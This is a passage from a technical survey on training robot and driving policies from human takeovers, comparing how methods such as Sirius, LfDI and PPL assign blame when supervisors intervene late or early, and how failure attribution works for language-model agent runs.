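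All of this assumes someone knows the delay. Even a person studying the recording afterwards may be unable to tell exactly when things went wrong. *FailPoint-X* (2026), a benchmark for training robots from takeovers, has annotators mark each failure as an interval, with a target width of 10 to 40 frames. The interval starts at the earliest frame where the failure might have begun and ends where it has clearly happened. Annotators can also flag that no single frame marks the event. If the delay is known only to be between 10 and 40 steps, a 15-step window may cover anywhere from 38% to all of the faulty steps.

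### Dropping the steps before a takeover

One way to limit the damage is to rely less on the label. *Robot Learning on the Job* (Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues, 2022) presents Sirius, a system in which a robot arm works under supervision while its policy keeps learning from the results. Sirius also sets aside the 15 steps before each takeover, but it does so because the operator took about 2 seconds on average to react, which is roughly 15 of the robot's actions. The two groups thus derived the same number from different quantities, and neither group's choice would carry over to another robot or supervisor.

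Sirius learns by behavioural cloning, with a weight on each step. It divides the data into four classes and fixes the share of the training that each should have. A step's weight is its class's intended share divided by its actual share. Corrections get half of the training and pre-takeover steps get none, while demonstrations keep their actual share and the robot's remaining steps fill the rest. For example:

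| Class | Share of data | Share of training | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 20% | 20% | 1 |
| Corrections | 12% | 50% | 4.2 |
| Steps just before a takeover | 8% | 0% | 0 |
| Other robot steps | 60% | 30% | 0.5 |

A weight of zero stops the policy from copying a step, whereas EIL's bad label teaches it to avoid the step. After the takeover at step 15, Sirius would lose 15 examples of correct driving past a parked van, but the policy wouldn't learn from them to avoid vans. Dropping steps helps less when the window is too short. With the takeover at step 48, steps 20 to 32 stay in the data as ordinary robot steps, and the policy keeps copying its own wrong steering at half weight.

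Liu and colleagues tested Sirius on four tasks, including fitting gears onto shafts and packing coffee pods. Two tasks were simulated and two used a real arm. After three rounds, its policies succeeded more often on every task than those of an earlier method that gives corrections extra weight but has no pre-takeover class. Sirius also treats demonstrations differently, so that comparison does not isolate the window's effect. In a separate test that did isolate it, the researchers treated the pre-takeover steps as ordinary robot steps, and success fell on both simulated tasks. This shows that a 15-step window was better than none, but not that 15 was the best length.

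They also tried penalising these steps by training a reinforcement learning method on the data that Sirius had collected, with a reward of −0.25 for each pre-takeover step, 0.25 for each corrective step and 1 for finishing the task. It did worse than Sirius, but the two methods differ in much more than the penalty. Each task had only one operator, so the 2-second reaction time may reflect that person as much as robot supervision in general.

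### Leaving a gap between good and bad

EIL has to call every step before the window good enough. Sa, Stulov and Bhageria (2026), in *ValueFormer*, avoid this by leaving some steps unlabelled. They trained a detector that watches a two-armed robot making sandwiches and estimates at each moment whether something is going wrong. The labels depend on the time before or after a takeover:

- More than 5 seconds before the takeover, the robot is doing fine.
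- Between 5 and 1.5 seconds before, there is no label, and these moments do not count in training the detector's alarm.
- From 1.5 seconds before the takeover to 3 seconds after it, something is wrong.

At the van, 1.5 seconds is 15 steps, so the steps marked as bad before each takeover are the same as in the table above. The labels differ at step 48, where the 13 missed steps now fall in the gap and no longer count as good. In general, with a gap of g steps, a method wrongly accepts max(0, d − w − g) faulty steps. The gap is 35 steps here, so this number is zero for any delay up to 50 steps. A slow drift with a delay of 120 steps would still leave 70 faulty steps labelled as good. The gap doesn't help with the takeover at step 15, where all 15 steps marked as bad are harmless.

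Sa and colleagues compared two versions of the detector. One learned only from mistakes people had marked by hand, and the other also learned from takeover labels, which supplied 20% of its training frames. They had 134 recordings with 333 takeovers, and kept 24 recordings for testing. Both versions could raise false alarms on 5% of frames.

| Measure | Hand-marked mistakes only | With takeover labels |
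|---|---|---|
| Average precision (1 is perfect) | 0.38 | 0.82 |
| Mistakes flagged before the takeover | 35% | 95% |
| Median warning before the takeover | 1.2 s | 2.4 s |

All 48 versions of the detector trained with takeover labels, including some whose bad label began 2 seconds before the takeover, had higher average precision than any of the 6 trained without them. Exactly where the bad label begins may therefore matter little for this detector.

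Sa and colleagues acknowledge that the labels in the test also came from takeovers. The scores therefore measure how well the detector agrees with the operator about when to step in. If the operator steps in needlessly, a detector trained on those takeovers would raise needless alarms and still score well. At the van, a detector that had learned to predict the takeover at step 15 would score very well on this test, even in the episode where the policy would have passed safely. Sa and colleagues regard the warning time as an exception, because they measured it from the recorded moment of takeover. It does show that the detector gives a warning before the operator steps in, but not that each warning came after a real error.

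Judging by their results, 1.5 seconds may also be too short. The median warning of 2.4 seconds falls inside the unlabelled gap, where training neither encouraged nor discouraged an alarm. Yet they report that the detector's predictions lag the true failure by several seconds. If both figures hold for the same mistakes, errors often began well before the stretch labelled bad, and some may have begun before the gap.

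The researchers then used the detector to choose which steps the robot's policy should copy. In episodes with a takeover, they gave zero weight to the policy's own steps wherever the detector flagged a problem. This is similar to Sirius, except that the dropped stretch can vary from one takeover to the next. The resulting policy completed 17 of 20 sandwiches, compared with 14 of 20 for a policy trained only with extra weight on corrections. That difference could easily be chance (p = 0.45). On four occasions, the policy trained without the detector picked up an ingredient it had already placed. The policy trained with the detector never did, but the two policies were tested in separate sessions.

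How far the bad label should run past the takeover is a separate choice, corresponding to αE in EIL. Spencer and colleagues could set it to zero because their driver recovered at once, but the operator of a humanoid robot may need a moment to adapt to the robot's position before repairing anything. *ROVE* (2026), a method for training humanoids from takeovers, tests this on a whiteboard-erasing task by varying where a penalty is placed. When the penalty came after the adaptation, the robot succeeded 65% of the time. When it came at the start of the takeover, so that the adaptation counted as part of the recovery, success fell to 50%. Both figures come from a version that looked 50 steps ahead. The standard version looks 16 steps ahead, places the penalty after the adaptation, and reached 80%. *ROVE* concludes that starting the recovery label slightly late is safer, because that loses only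 a few useful actions, whereas starting it early treats the operator's adjustments as good actions.

### Moving the correction back in time

A method can also replace the actions before a takeover instead of marking them as bad. In *Learning from Interventions Using Hierarchical Policies for Safe Learning*, Bi, Dhiman and colleagues (2020) included the supervisor's delay in their problem statement, after noticing that a simulated car could be out of its lane for several frames before the supervisor reacted. Their backtracking technique keeps the last M steps in memory. When the supervisor takes over, it keeps the recorded states but replaces the actions with a gradual transition from what the policy did M steps ago to what the supervisor does now. If the car was steering straight ahead four steps earlier and the supervisor steers 0.4 to the left, an even transition gives 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3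 for the steps in between. The policy then learns to copy these actions.

Backtracking assumes that the action M steps ago was still a good one, so M has to be longer than the delay. With M = 15, the transition for the takeover at step 35 would begin at step 20, when the first wrong action occurs. For the takeover at step 48, it would begin at step 33, well into the drift. A long M causes a different problem when the takeover is anticipatory. If a nervous supervisor swings wide at step 15, backtracking spreads that swing over the steps before it, and the policy learns to start turning away from the van even earlier.

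Bi and colleagues combined this with a two-part policy. One part predicts where the car should be k steps from now, and the other chooses the action to get it there. The idea is that a late supervisor still brings the car back to the right place, so its position shortly after the correction is a better guide than the late actions. They tried k from 1 to 15 at four frames per second, and k = 5, or 1.25 seconds, worked best. With a smaller k the policy had too little foresight, and with a larger k it could not learn to reach the goal.

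In a simulated town with 80 other vehicles, each technique helped by itself, and the car drove longest and furthest without a takeover when they used both. They also ran backtracking on a small truck among pedestrians, where the need for takeovers fell over successive rounds. They did not run a competing method on the truck. They describe their approximation of what the supervisor wanted as heuristic and leave a more principled one to future work.

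Schwager, Anastasio and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Driver Satisfaction with a Driving Function Learning from Implicit Human Feedback*, tried a similar idea with 43 people in a driving simulator. Their system is a cruise control that sets its speed from a map and adjusts that speed wherever the driver has used the pedals or changed the set speed. They cite both EIL and backtracking as models for handling late corrections, but their system has no set of bad states. They were studying preferences more than errors, since most drivers who override such a system simply want to go faster or slower.

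When a driver presses a pedal, the system stretches that stretch of driving backwards along the road. A point x moves to

x′ = x − 0.5 × (x_end − x)

where x_end is the place at which the driver released the pedal. If the driver presses the accelerator from 100 to 140 metres, the adjusted stretch runs from 80 to 140 metres. The start can move back by at most 3 seconds of driving. The system then takes the average of the driver's speed and its own, because people tend to overreact as well as react late, and smooths the result. The window therefore grows with the length of the correction, which is an odd proxy for delay: a driver who reacts immediately but keeps a foot on the pedal gets a longer adjustment than one who reacts late and briefly.

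The participants drove a 4.5-kilometre country road several times, first with the ordinary system and then with the adaptive one. Their general satisfaction rose from 3.69 to 4.27 out of 5, and the share of driving time in which they were overriding the system fell from 54.68% to 22.97%. Most of that fall came from changes to the set speed, which the system copied without stretching them backward. Time spent on the pedals, which fell from 22.32% to 12.04%, is a better measure of the stretch's effect. But pedal use can't isolate that effect, because no group drove with a system that learned from the pedals without stretching the correction. Practice may also have contributed, since everyone had already driven the same road before trying the adaptive system.

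A wrong adjustment in this system affects only one place on one road, whereas a wrong label in EIL can change how the policy behaves wherever the scene looks similar. Even so, the system learned from every pedal press, including accidental ones, and the affected drivers found the results difficult and irritating to undo. Schwager and colleagues suggest sorting interventions by cause and adjusting the speed only where the same driver steps in consistently over several drives.

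## Finding the faulty steps when the takeover came late

When a supervisor takes over late, the log contains many steps before the takeover, some correct and some faulty. A fixed window separates them only by their distance from the takeover. Other methods treat the takeover as a sign that something before it was bad, and use many episodes to identify it.

### Spreading blame over the likely delays

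A small change to the fixed window is to give it soft edges. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, did this with TAMER, a system that learns from a person who watches it act and presses one key to approve and another to disapprove. They assume that each key press refers to one earlier step, without knowing which. Each step gets a share of the credit equal to the probability that the person was responding to it:

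credit for a step = ∫ f(x) dx, from the time since the step ended to the time since it began

Here f is the distribution of human delays, and the shares add up to 1. TAMER weights the recent steps by these shares when it fits its prediction of the person's feedback.

In one test, 19 people trained a simulated car that had to rock back and forth to climb a hill. The car acted about every 0.15 seconds, and Knox and Stone assumed that trainers responded 0.2 to 0.6 seconds after an action, with every delay in that range equally likely. If a key press comes just as a step ends, that step gets no credit, the step before it gets 25%, and the two steps before that get 37.5% each. For the first five attempts, the trained cars did better on average than a well-tuned reinforcement learning program, and then the program caught up. The experiment did not compare different delay distributions, so it doesn't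 show how much this distribution helped.

At the parked van, the same distribution would attribute the takeover at step 35 to steps 29 to 32, and the takeover at step 48 to steps 42 to 45. All of these steps are faulty, but none is close to step 20, where the error began. The distribution covers only the time a person needs to press a key, which is much shorter than the usual delay in reacting to a slow drift. A wider distribution would reach step 20, but it has the same drawback as a longer fixed window.

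TAMER also learns nothing from steps where the trainer gives no feedback, because the trainer may have stopped paying attention. Unlike EIL, it therefore never marks the early part of a drift as good because a distracted supervisor missed it, but it makes no use of most of the log.

### Bad steps that add up

Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator*, model a person who reacts to an accumulation of bad steps, such as a passenger who finally asks the car to stop. Each step has a hidden cost, and the probability that the person ends the episode at step h is

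P(end at step h) = ρ(c₁ + c₂ + … + c_h − b)

The c's are the costs so far, b sets how tolerant the person is, and ρ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. Costs can be negative, so good driving can make up for earlier mistakes.

Suppose b is 6, each faulty step at the van carries a penalty of 0.3, and correct steps carry none. Before the drift, the chance of a stop at each step is about 0.2%. It rises to 5% after 10 faulty steps and 50% after 20. A person whose standards don't change could therefore stop the car at quite different points.

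The learner looks for the costs that make the whole record most probable, including every step at which the person let the car continue. Those steps help it recognize harmless events that come before a bad one. If the van comes into view well before the drift and people rarely stop the car in between, the van's cost must be low, even if a drift follows every time. Tennenholtz and colleagues prove that, with a limited number of states and actions, the error in each estimated cost shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of times the learner has visited that state and action. The guarantee weakens where a stop is almost certain or almost impossible, because one more bad step then hardly changes the probability of a stop.

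This reasoning holds only if the supervisor is watching. If the supervisor looks away as the drift begins, the steps without a takeover count as evidence that drifting is harmless.

For larger problems, the researchers trained neural networks to predict stops from the summed cost of a recent window. They tested this in a driving game that rewards overtaking, with a simulated passenger who disliked the car collecting coins and forgot each coin after 30 decisions. The resulting policy earned an average reward of 8.7, compared with 5.3 for a policy that ignored the stops and 5.9 for one that received a fixed penalty for each stop.

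A window half the true length lowered the reward to 7.2, and one twice the true length gave 8.3, both within about one standard deviation of the original result. The right length may matter less here than in EIL because a longer window only adds steps that could be bad, while in EIL it marks every added step as bad.

A second version used human judgements. Five people watched recorded drives and marked where they would have stopped the car for "continual discomfort", which gave 512 examples. A model trained on those examples then replaced the passenger, so no human stopped the car during training. The cost-based policy scored 8.3 and the fixed penalty scored 7.4, but this difference was smaller than the spread between runs.

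### Asking supervisors how late they were

Neither of these methods uses information about how late a particular takeover was. Zhu and colleagues ask the supervisor. Their method, Learning from Delayed Interventions (LfDI), also assumes that people respond to accumulated cost, but only over the last w steps or so. A takeover occurs at step t when

c\*(sₜ₋w, aₜ₋w) + … + c\*(sₜ, aₜ) > α

c\* is the supervisor's private cost for each state and action, and α is how much the supervisor tolerates before acting. An attentive supervisor has a low α and a distracted one a high α, though a single severe error can exceed either at once. A rule based on a run of steps fits the finding by Teegavarapu and colleagues that people react to stalled progress more than to one bad action.

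People can't report α as an exact number, so LfDI asks them to grade each takeover afterwards:

| Grade | Situation at the takeover |
|---|---|
| 1 | The policy has made a minor mistake, such as a small deviation |
| 2 | The car will crash within 10 steps, has slowed down a lot, or has missed a clear chance to finish the task |
| 3 | The run will end unless the supervisor acts immediately |
| 4 | The car has crashed, or the supervisor can no longer prevent it |

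The takeover at step 35 would get grade 1, because the car is still 25 steps from leaving the road. The takeover at step 48, two steps before the point of no return, would get grade 3. The supervisor grades how bad things had become, which is easier to judge than how many steps had passed. The scale has no grade for a takeover before any mistake, so the supervisor who acts at step 15 could not answer accurately.

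The method then works as follows:

1. A partly trained policy drives while a person supervises. At first the person aims to step in early. After a set number of takeovers, the target grade rises, to imitate someone who grows less attentive as the policy improves. The policy trains on the new corrections after each drive.
2. The person grades the actual delay of each takeover. The researchers also record unsupervised drives and give grade 4 to any that end in a crash or other failure.
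3. LfDI cuts the drives into segments of w steps and pairs segments that ended in a takeover with segments that did not.
4. It trains a cost function on these pairs and on the corrections.
5. It trains a final policy to copy the corrections and to choose low-cost actions in every recorded state.

In step 3, LfDI uses only pairs of segments whose grades show which one has the higher cost. A segment that ended in a takeover must have a cost above its grade αᵢ, and a segment in which the supervisor did not act must have a cost no higher than its grade αⱼ. The takeover segment therefore has the higher cost whenever αᵢ is at least as high as αⱼ. LfDI leaves out pairs where αᵢ is lower, because either segment could have the higher cost.

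At the van, the supervisor who takes over at step 48 still lets the car continue at step 45, after 26 faulty steps, while the supervisor who takes over at step 35 acts after only 15. A learner without grades would conclude that 15 faulty steps are worse than 26. LfDI discards that pair because a grade 1 takeover doesn't show what a grade 3 supervisor would tolerate.

### From comparisons to a cost for each step

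For each usable pair, the cost function adds up its estimates for the two segments, giving totals Cᵢ for the one with the takeover and Cⱼ for the other. It then predicts

P(segment i cost more) = e^(Cᵢ) / (e^(Cᵢ) + e^(Cⱼ))

The loss is −ln P. If the totals are 3 and 1, the probability P is 88% and the loss is 0.13. If the totals are reversed, P is 12% and the loss is 2.13. Training adjusts the cost of individual steps until the totals are in the right order.

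Comparisons cannot fix the zero point. Since both segments have the same number of steps, adding 5 to the cost of every step changes nothing. That matters because the final policy tries to bring its costs to zero. LfDI therefore trains on a second loss, which uses the states where the supervisor was driving. It adds a random error ε to the supervisor's action a\* and asks the cost function to predict the size of that error:

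(c(s, a\* + ε) − |ε|)²

The supervisor's own action should get a penalty of 0, and steering that differs from it by 0.3 should get a penalty of 0.3. This assumes that supervisors act well, but in the Q-OIL study, the human's action was better than the robot's in only 51.8% to 69.9% of corrections.

To see how comparisons can clear a harmless precursor, suppose that a segment's cost depends only on whether it contains a parked van and whether it contains a drift. Supervisors take over after a drift and at no other time, and all the grades are the same. The table gives the loss for two sets of costs:

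| Ended in a takeover | Did not | Drift costs 2, van costs 0 | Drift and van cost 1 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Van and drift | Van | 0.127 | 0.313 |
| Van and drift | Empty road | 0.127 | 0.127 |
| Drift | Van | 0.127 | 0.693 |
| Drift | Empty road | 0.127 | 0.313 |

The total loss is about 0.51 if all the blame is put on the drift and 1.45 if it is split between the drift and the van, so training shifts the blame to the drift. Most of the difference comes from the third row, where the human took over after a drift without a van but not after a van without a drift.

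A fixed window can use the same drives, but it labels each step in the window individually as bad. Van steps are then labeled bad before a takeover but good in safe drives, so the learner has to compromise. LfDI only requires the takeover segment to have a higher total. The drift alone can account for this, so the safe drives and the takeovers don't conflict.

If every segment with a van also has a drift, and every drift happens near a van, only the second row remains. Its loss is 0.127 for both sets of costs, and would be the same if the van had a cost of 2 and the drift a cost of 0. More data of the same kind would not help. Which costs the system learns then depends on details such as LfDI's penalty on large network weights. In a simple table of costs, a penalty on squared values would split the cost equally between the van and the drift, and the policy would learn to avoid parked vans.

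Even partial overlap can cause trouble. If vans appear in most takeover segments and few others, the van will keep some of the cost. Earlier segments of the same drive help only a little. A segment that ends before the drift contains the van alone, as in the first row, which shows that the drift adds cost but not that the van has no cost. The second loss can resolve this if the supervisor has driven past parked vans, because it sets the cost of the supervisor's steering there to zero. Otherwise, someone has to collect drives in which the van and the drift occur separately.

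### Results with human supervisors

Zhu and colleagues tested LfDI with human supervisors on three simulated driving tasks. The largest gain was on a busy four-lane highway, where the aim was to travel as far as possible in 500 steps. A run ended early if the car hit another vehicle or left the road.

| Method | Runs that ended early | Distance | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| LfDI | 34% | 928 | 2.23 |
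| People compare pairs of segments | 83% | 513 | 2.30 |
| Second loss only, no comparisons | 84% | 381 | 2.18 |
| Copying corrections (HG-DAgger) | 85% | 510 | 2.34 |
| EIL | 100% | 130 | 2.77 |

LfDI drove about 5% slower than the policy that copied corrections, but it covered 82% more distance because its runs lasted longer. Average speed doesn't show whether LfDI slowed down only where that was sensible.

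The method in the second row also uses comparisons. People chose between the segments in 2,200 pairs, which is about as many judgements as there were takeovers in LfDI's data. LfDI gets its comparisons from the takeovers, and it can pair each takeover with a great many uninterrupted segments.

EIL did badly even though the researchers adapted it to late takeovers. They tried windows of 5 and 30 steps. Marking all 30 steps as bad worked poorly, and so did treating everything outside the 5-step window as good, so they counted only steps outside the 30-step window as good. They attribute the remaining failures to an overly optimistic cost function, since the delays left some unsafe driving among the good examples. On the roundabout task, however, EIL's runs ended early less often than those of the policy that copied corrections.

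Zhu and colleagues also removed or changed parts of LfDI on the highway task:

| Version of LfDI | Runs that ended early |
|---|---|
| Several cost functions instead of one | 28% |
| Standard | 34% |
| No unsupervised drives | 50% |
| Imprecise delay grades | 58% |
| Comparisons only, no second loss | 99% |

To test imprecise grades, the researchers replaced the supervisor's own grade with the target they had given the supervisor. The rise from 34% to 58% shows that the supervisor's grades carry information, though LfDI stayed ahead of the other methods even with poor grades. The unsupervised drives also helped considerably. Without them, the figures are 50% for LfDI and 85% for copying corrections, and this gap better measures what the takeovers alone contributed. Training on the comparisons without the second loss failed almost completely, as expected if nothing fixed the zero point, and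 training on the second loss without the comparisons failed nearly as often.

The gains were smaller on the other two tasks. At a roundabout, 24% of LfDI's runs ended early, compared with 36% for copying corrections, and LfDI completed the task more often (72% against 61%). At an intersection, 40% of LfDI's runs ended early, compared with 45% for copying corrections, and both methods completed about half of their runs. Other cars in that simulator sometimes crash and block the road, which limits how well any policy can do. The highway task also had the most takeovers, over 2,200, and Zhu and colleagues expect LfDI to benefit more than other methods from many late takeovers.

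### The effect of delay with a simulated supervisor

The driving results don't show how much harm the delay itself does, because nobody repeated those tasks with prompt takeovers. Zhu and colleagues tested the effect of delay on Humanoid, a simulated walking figure. It is too complex for a person to control, so a program supervised it and an expert policy supplied the corrections. The program judged each action by its squared difference from the expert's action, so it could apply any tolerance exactly.

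The researchers trained policies by copying corrections from three sets of data, all the same size:

| Delay in the data | Average reward |
|---|---|
| Low | 4165 |
| Average | 3714 |
| High | 3343 |

High delay reduced the policy's reward by about 20%. The expert was equally skilled in all three cases, so the difference must come from where the corrections began.

On high-delay data with only 150 takeovers, LfDI scored 3863, compared with 3344 for copying corrections and 2433 for EIL. LfDI recovered roughly three-fifths of the reward lost to delay. But the version trained on direct comparisons of segments scored 3739, which differs from LfDI's score by well within the variation between results. The test was also easier for LfDI than one with a human supervisor would be, because the simulated supervisor follows the accumulated-cost rule perfectly and grades its own delay without error.

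### The earliest step whose correction prevents failure

LfDI estimates costs without ever checking what would have happened if the policy had acted differently. Research on language-model agents uses a definition of the faulty step that depends on exactly that. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, studied teams of agents that take turns working on a task. A mistake is *decisive* if correcting it, and then continuing correctly, would turn the failure into a success. If several mistakes qualify, they choose the earliest:

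t\* = the smallest t such that the original run fails and the run corrected at step t succeeds

In the van example, this gives step 20, the error onset. Correct steering from step 40 would also save the car, but the first mistake came earlier.

Zhang and colleagues built Who&When, a set of 184 failed runs from 127 agent systems, to test whether language models could identify this step. Three experts spent 84 hours in total labelling the runs and were unsure about 15% to 30% of their own labels. The best method had GPT-4o read the log one step at a time and stop at the first mistake it found. It named the right step in 14.2% of cases, averaged over two types of system and over tests where GPT-4o was and wasn't given the correct answer to the task.

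Accuracy has risen a lot since then. The table covers runs where the model did not have the correct answer. Runs from automatically generated systems have at most 10 steps, while those from a hand-built system have up to 130.

| Method | Generated systems | Hand-built system |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| Best result by Zhang and colleagues | 16.6% | 8.8% |
| Adaptive Influence Graphs | 55.2% | 29.3% |
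| SOAP | 47.6% | 34.5% |

In *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Bakish, Dudai and colleagues (2026) have a model draw a graph of what each part of the run took from earlier parts, then trace the error backwards. Much of their gain came from using a newer model, which reached 46.4% on the generated systems by reading the plain log. In *DeFA*, Deng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) also trace how errors spread, and report 52.7% on all 184 runs together.

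SOAP comes from Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* It addresses a problem they call downstream contamination, where later steps look worse than the original mistake because they inherit its effects. One wrong click can lead to a string of error messages, and a method that scores each step separately will pick one of those. SOAP raises a step's score when the steps that depend on it look bad:

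new score = own score + γ × weighted average score of later steps

The weights come from how strongly a language model's attention links each later step to the earlier one, and γ is between 0 and 1.

LfDI could have the same problem. Before every late takeover, the car is far off its path for a while, so the cost function may assign most of the cost to that stretch and little to the first steering mistake. The final policy takes into account only the cost of its current action, not where that action leads, so the cost function would then do little to make it correct a drift early.

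### Checking blame by replaying the run

High scores on these benchmarks can be misleading. Deng and colleagues reached 80.3% on part of Who&When Pro, a newer benchmark whose creators insert an error at a known step. But *Auditing Failure Attribution* (2026) found that, for one of the benchmark's agents, inserting the error also removes all reasoning after the faulty step, so picking the last step that contains reasoning finds the error 99.7% of the time.

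Naagarajan and Streif (2026), in *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, found a similar shortcut in customer-service tasks, where always naming the last step was right for 67% to 96% of failures in three sets of runs. When they replayed 596 failures, only 66 contained an action that made the goal unreachable. In the rest, the agent gave up while success was still possible, and the label marked where it stopped. They used replay to find the step after which success was impossible, which would be step 50 in the van example, so they were answering a different question from Zhang and colleagues.

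Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, test a diagnosis by changing the blamed step and checking whether the agent then succeeds. They restore a simulated office to its exact state before that step, replace that one action and let the same agent continue five times. They then subtract the success rate of a placebo, in which the agent repeats its original action and continues, because the agent can recover by itself. On 62 failures averaging 66 steps, the best of 13 models raised the success rate by 51.3 percentage points. Making one strong model always change the last step lowered its score by 17.1 points.

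Replay can separate steps that always occur together, since it changes one and leaves the other unchanged. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) applied it to a synthetic example in which two steps jointly caused a failure and a third was harmless. The method gave the two causes almost equal credit (0.44 and 0.45) and the harmless step about zero.

Changing a single action works better for an agent that makes one wrong decision, such as refunding the wrong order, than for a drifting car. If replay corrected the car's steering at step 20 and returned control to the same policy, the car would probably steer wrongly again at step 21, and no single step would appear decisive. The correction would have to last for several steps. Replay also requires researchers to restore a state exactly, which is possible in a simulator but rarely on a road.

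Canale and Soulis also had five models supervise runs as they happened. The models could replace one action, just before it took irreversible effect, and did not know whether the run would fail. GPT-6.1 Sol, one of the best at diagnosing finished runs, was the weakest live supervisor, scoring 14.5 points lower than it had when diagnosing the same runs after they finished.

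## Assigning blame when the takeover came before any error

Replaying a run can identify the faulty step only if the run contains one, and a run with an anticipatory takeover usually doesn't. The two takeovers at step 15 at the parked van left identical logs, although only the one in the first episode prevented a crash. A method that uses only the logged steps therefore cannot distinguish the two.

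When a person takes over before any error, the recorded run doesn't show whether a failure was coming or what the policy would have done wrong. With enough runs, a researcher can estimate how often a failure was coming, but finding out what the policy would have done wrong requires predicting steps that never happened.

### How many takeovers prevented a failure

Suppose that a policy would fail in 5% of its runs if nobody stepped in. Its supervisor takes over in 90% of those runs, and also in 20% of the runs that would have ended safely. These rates are invented, but they describe a fairly careful supervisor. In 1,000 runs, they give:

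| | Would have failed | Would have been safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | 45 | 190 | 235 |
| No takeover | 5 | 760 | 765 |

Only 45 of the 235 takeovers (19%) prevented a failure. The supervisor misses one failure in ten, but safe runs outnumber failing ones by 19 to 1, so even a modest rate of needless takeovers makes up most of the total. A learner that treats every takeover as proof that a failure was coming would be wrong about four times in five. If every takeover came before any error, a blame window would do even worse, because it would mark only correct driving as bad, even in the 45 runs that were heading for failure.

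The log doesn't contain the 19%. It shows 235 takeovers, 5 failures and 760 safe runs, but not how the 235 divide. Each row of the next table would produce exactly the same log:

| Runs that would fail | Failing runs the supervisor stops | Safe runs the supervisor stops | Takeovers that prevented a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 23.2% | 2% |
| 5% | 90% | 20% | 19% |
| 20% | 97.5% | 5% | 83% |

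Running the policy without a supervisor shows which row is right. If 5% of those runs fail, it is the middle row. This is easy in a simulator, but on a public road it would mean letting the crashes happen. The test also gives only an average failure rate, so the learner still wouldn't know which 45 takeovers were the useful ones.

### Comparing actions in states the car never reached

Predictive Preference Learning (PPL), the 2025 method by Cai and colleagues, doesn't try to settle whether a failure was coming. It trusts the supervisor's forecast and applies it to the states just ahead of the takeover:

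1. Once a second, or every 10 steps, the policy proposes an action. A program predicts the next H = 10 states by repeating that action and draws the path on the supervisor's screen, in green if it is safe and in red if it leads to a collision.
2. If the path looks bad, the supervisor takes over for the next 10 steps.
3. At each of those steps, the system records the supervisor's action a⁺ and the action a⁻ that the policy would have taken. It then predicts the next L states that the car would reach by repeating a⁻.
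4. It stores a preference for a⁺ over a⁻ in the current state and in each of the L predicted states.
5. The policy trains on these preferences and also copies the supervisor's real actions.

With L = 4, each step the supervisor drives yields one action to copy and five preferences. A 10-step takeover therefore yields 10 actions and 50 preferences, 40 of them in states the car never visited.

The loss has one part for each kind of data, averaged over the stored examples:

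loss = −ln σ(β ln π(a⁺ | s) − β ln π(a⁻ | s)) − ln π(a_h | s)

In the first part, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) and β is 0.1. This part is 0.81 when the policy gives the supervisor's action a tenth of the probability it gives its own, 0.69 when the two are equally likely, and 0.58 when the supervisor's action is ten times as likely. The second part is standard behavioural cloning, where a_h is the supervisor's action in a state the car actually reached.

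PPL only ranks two actions within a state and, unlike EIL, never marks the state itself as bad, which limits the harm from a needless takeover. If the first supervisor takes over in the second episode and keeps to the path the policy would have followed, a⁺ and a⁻ are almost the same action, and the policy learns almost nothing from the preference. But if the supervisor swings wide, the policy learns to give parked vans a wide berth.

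### Choosing how far ahead to copy the supervisor's action

The supervisor chose a⁺ for the state the car was in, so using it in later states is a guess. Suppose the policy is about to drift and the supervisor holds the wheel straight. Four steps into the predicted drift, holding straight is still better than drifting further, but by then the right action would be to steer back.

Cai and colleagues turn this into a bound on how much worse the trained policy is than the supervisor. J is the expected total reward of each, with later rewards discounted by γ:

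J(supervisor) − J(policy) ≤ U/(1 − γ) × [√((ε + 4(βM + ln 2)δ_pref)/(2β) + βM²/8) + 2δ_dist]

- δ_dist measures how far the states in the preference data differ from those the trained policy visits. A larger L normally reduces it by adding states that the policy is likely to reach.
- δ_pref measures how far the stored pairs of actions differ from what the supervisor and the policy would really have done in those states. A larger L increases it.
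- ε is how much higher the preference loss is for the trained policy than for the supervisor.
- U is the most that the choice of one action can change the supervisor's Q, and M limits how far the log probabilities of two actions can differ.

The bound explains why some middle value of L should work best, but it can't determine that value. The gap can never exceed U/(1 − γ), so the bound is informative only when the expression in square brackets is below 1. With β at 0.1 and ε at zero, that expression passes 1 once δ_pref reaches about 7%, even if every other term is as small as possible. The share of wrong labels could easily exceed 7% when the system copies one action onto several future states.

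The best L therefore has to be found by experiment. In a driving simulator, the success rate rose as L went from 2 to 4 steps (0.2 to 0.4 seconds of driving), then levelled off and eventually fell. Policies trained for 10,000 steps with L between 3 and 5 did better than the strongest rival method did after 15,000. For a task in which a robot arm places a metal ring over a peg, the researchers used an L of 6.

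### Results with human and simulated supervisors

Five students with driving licences supervised a simulated car in heavy traffic. They first practised until they had completed ten successful runs in a row. The researchers told them to step in only when the predicted path looked unsafe or illegal, or differed from what they wanted. The researchers trained each method for 10,000 steps, then tested the policies on new roads without a supervisor.

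| Method | Steps driven by the human | Runs that reached the destination |
|---|---|---|
| PPL | 2,900 | 76% |
| PVP | 4,900 | 46% |
| Thrifty-DAgger | 3,200 | 45% |
| IWR | 5,200 | 23% |
| EIL | 6,900 | 1% |

PVP trains a proxy value function to make takeovers rarer, Thrifty-DAgger requests human help when the policy's uncertainty is high, and IWR gives the human's corrections extra weight in imitation learning. The students themselves succeeded in 95% of runs. PPL's training took 12 minutes.

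A second set of experiments replaced the students with trained neural networks. In the driving task, the simulated supervisor took over whenever the predicted path included a crash, left the road or was too slow. In the two robot tasks, it took over when the predicted path would earn too little reward.

| Task | Supervisor's own success | PPL | PVP | EIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driving | 83% | 80% | 56% | 11% |
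| Wiping a whiteboard | 84% | 80% | 58% | 53% |
| Placing a ring over a peg | 60% | 51% | 35% | 25% |

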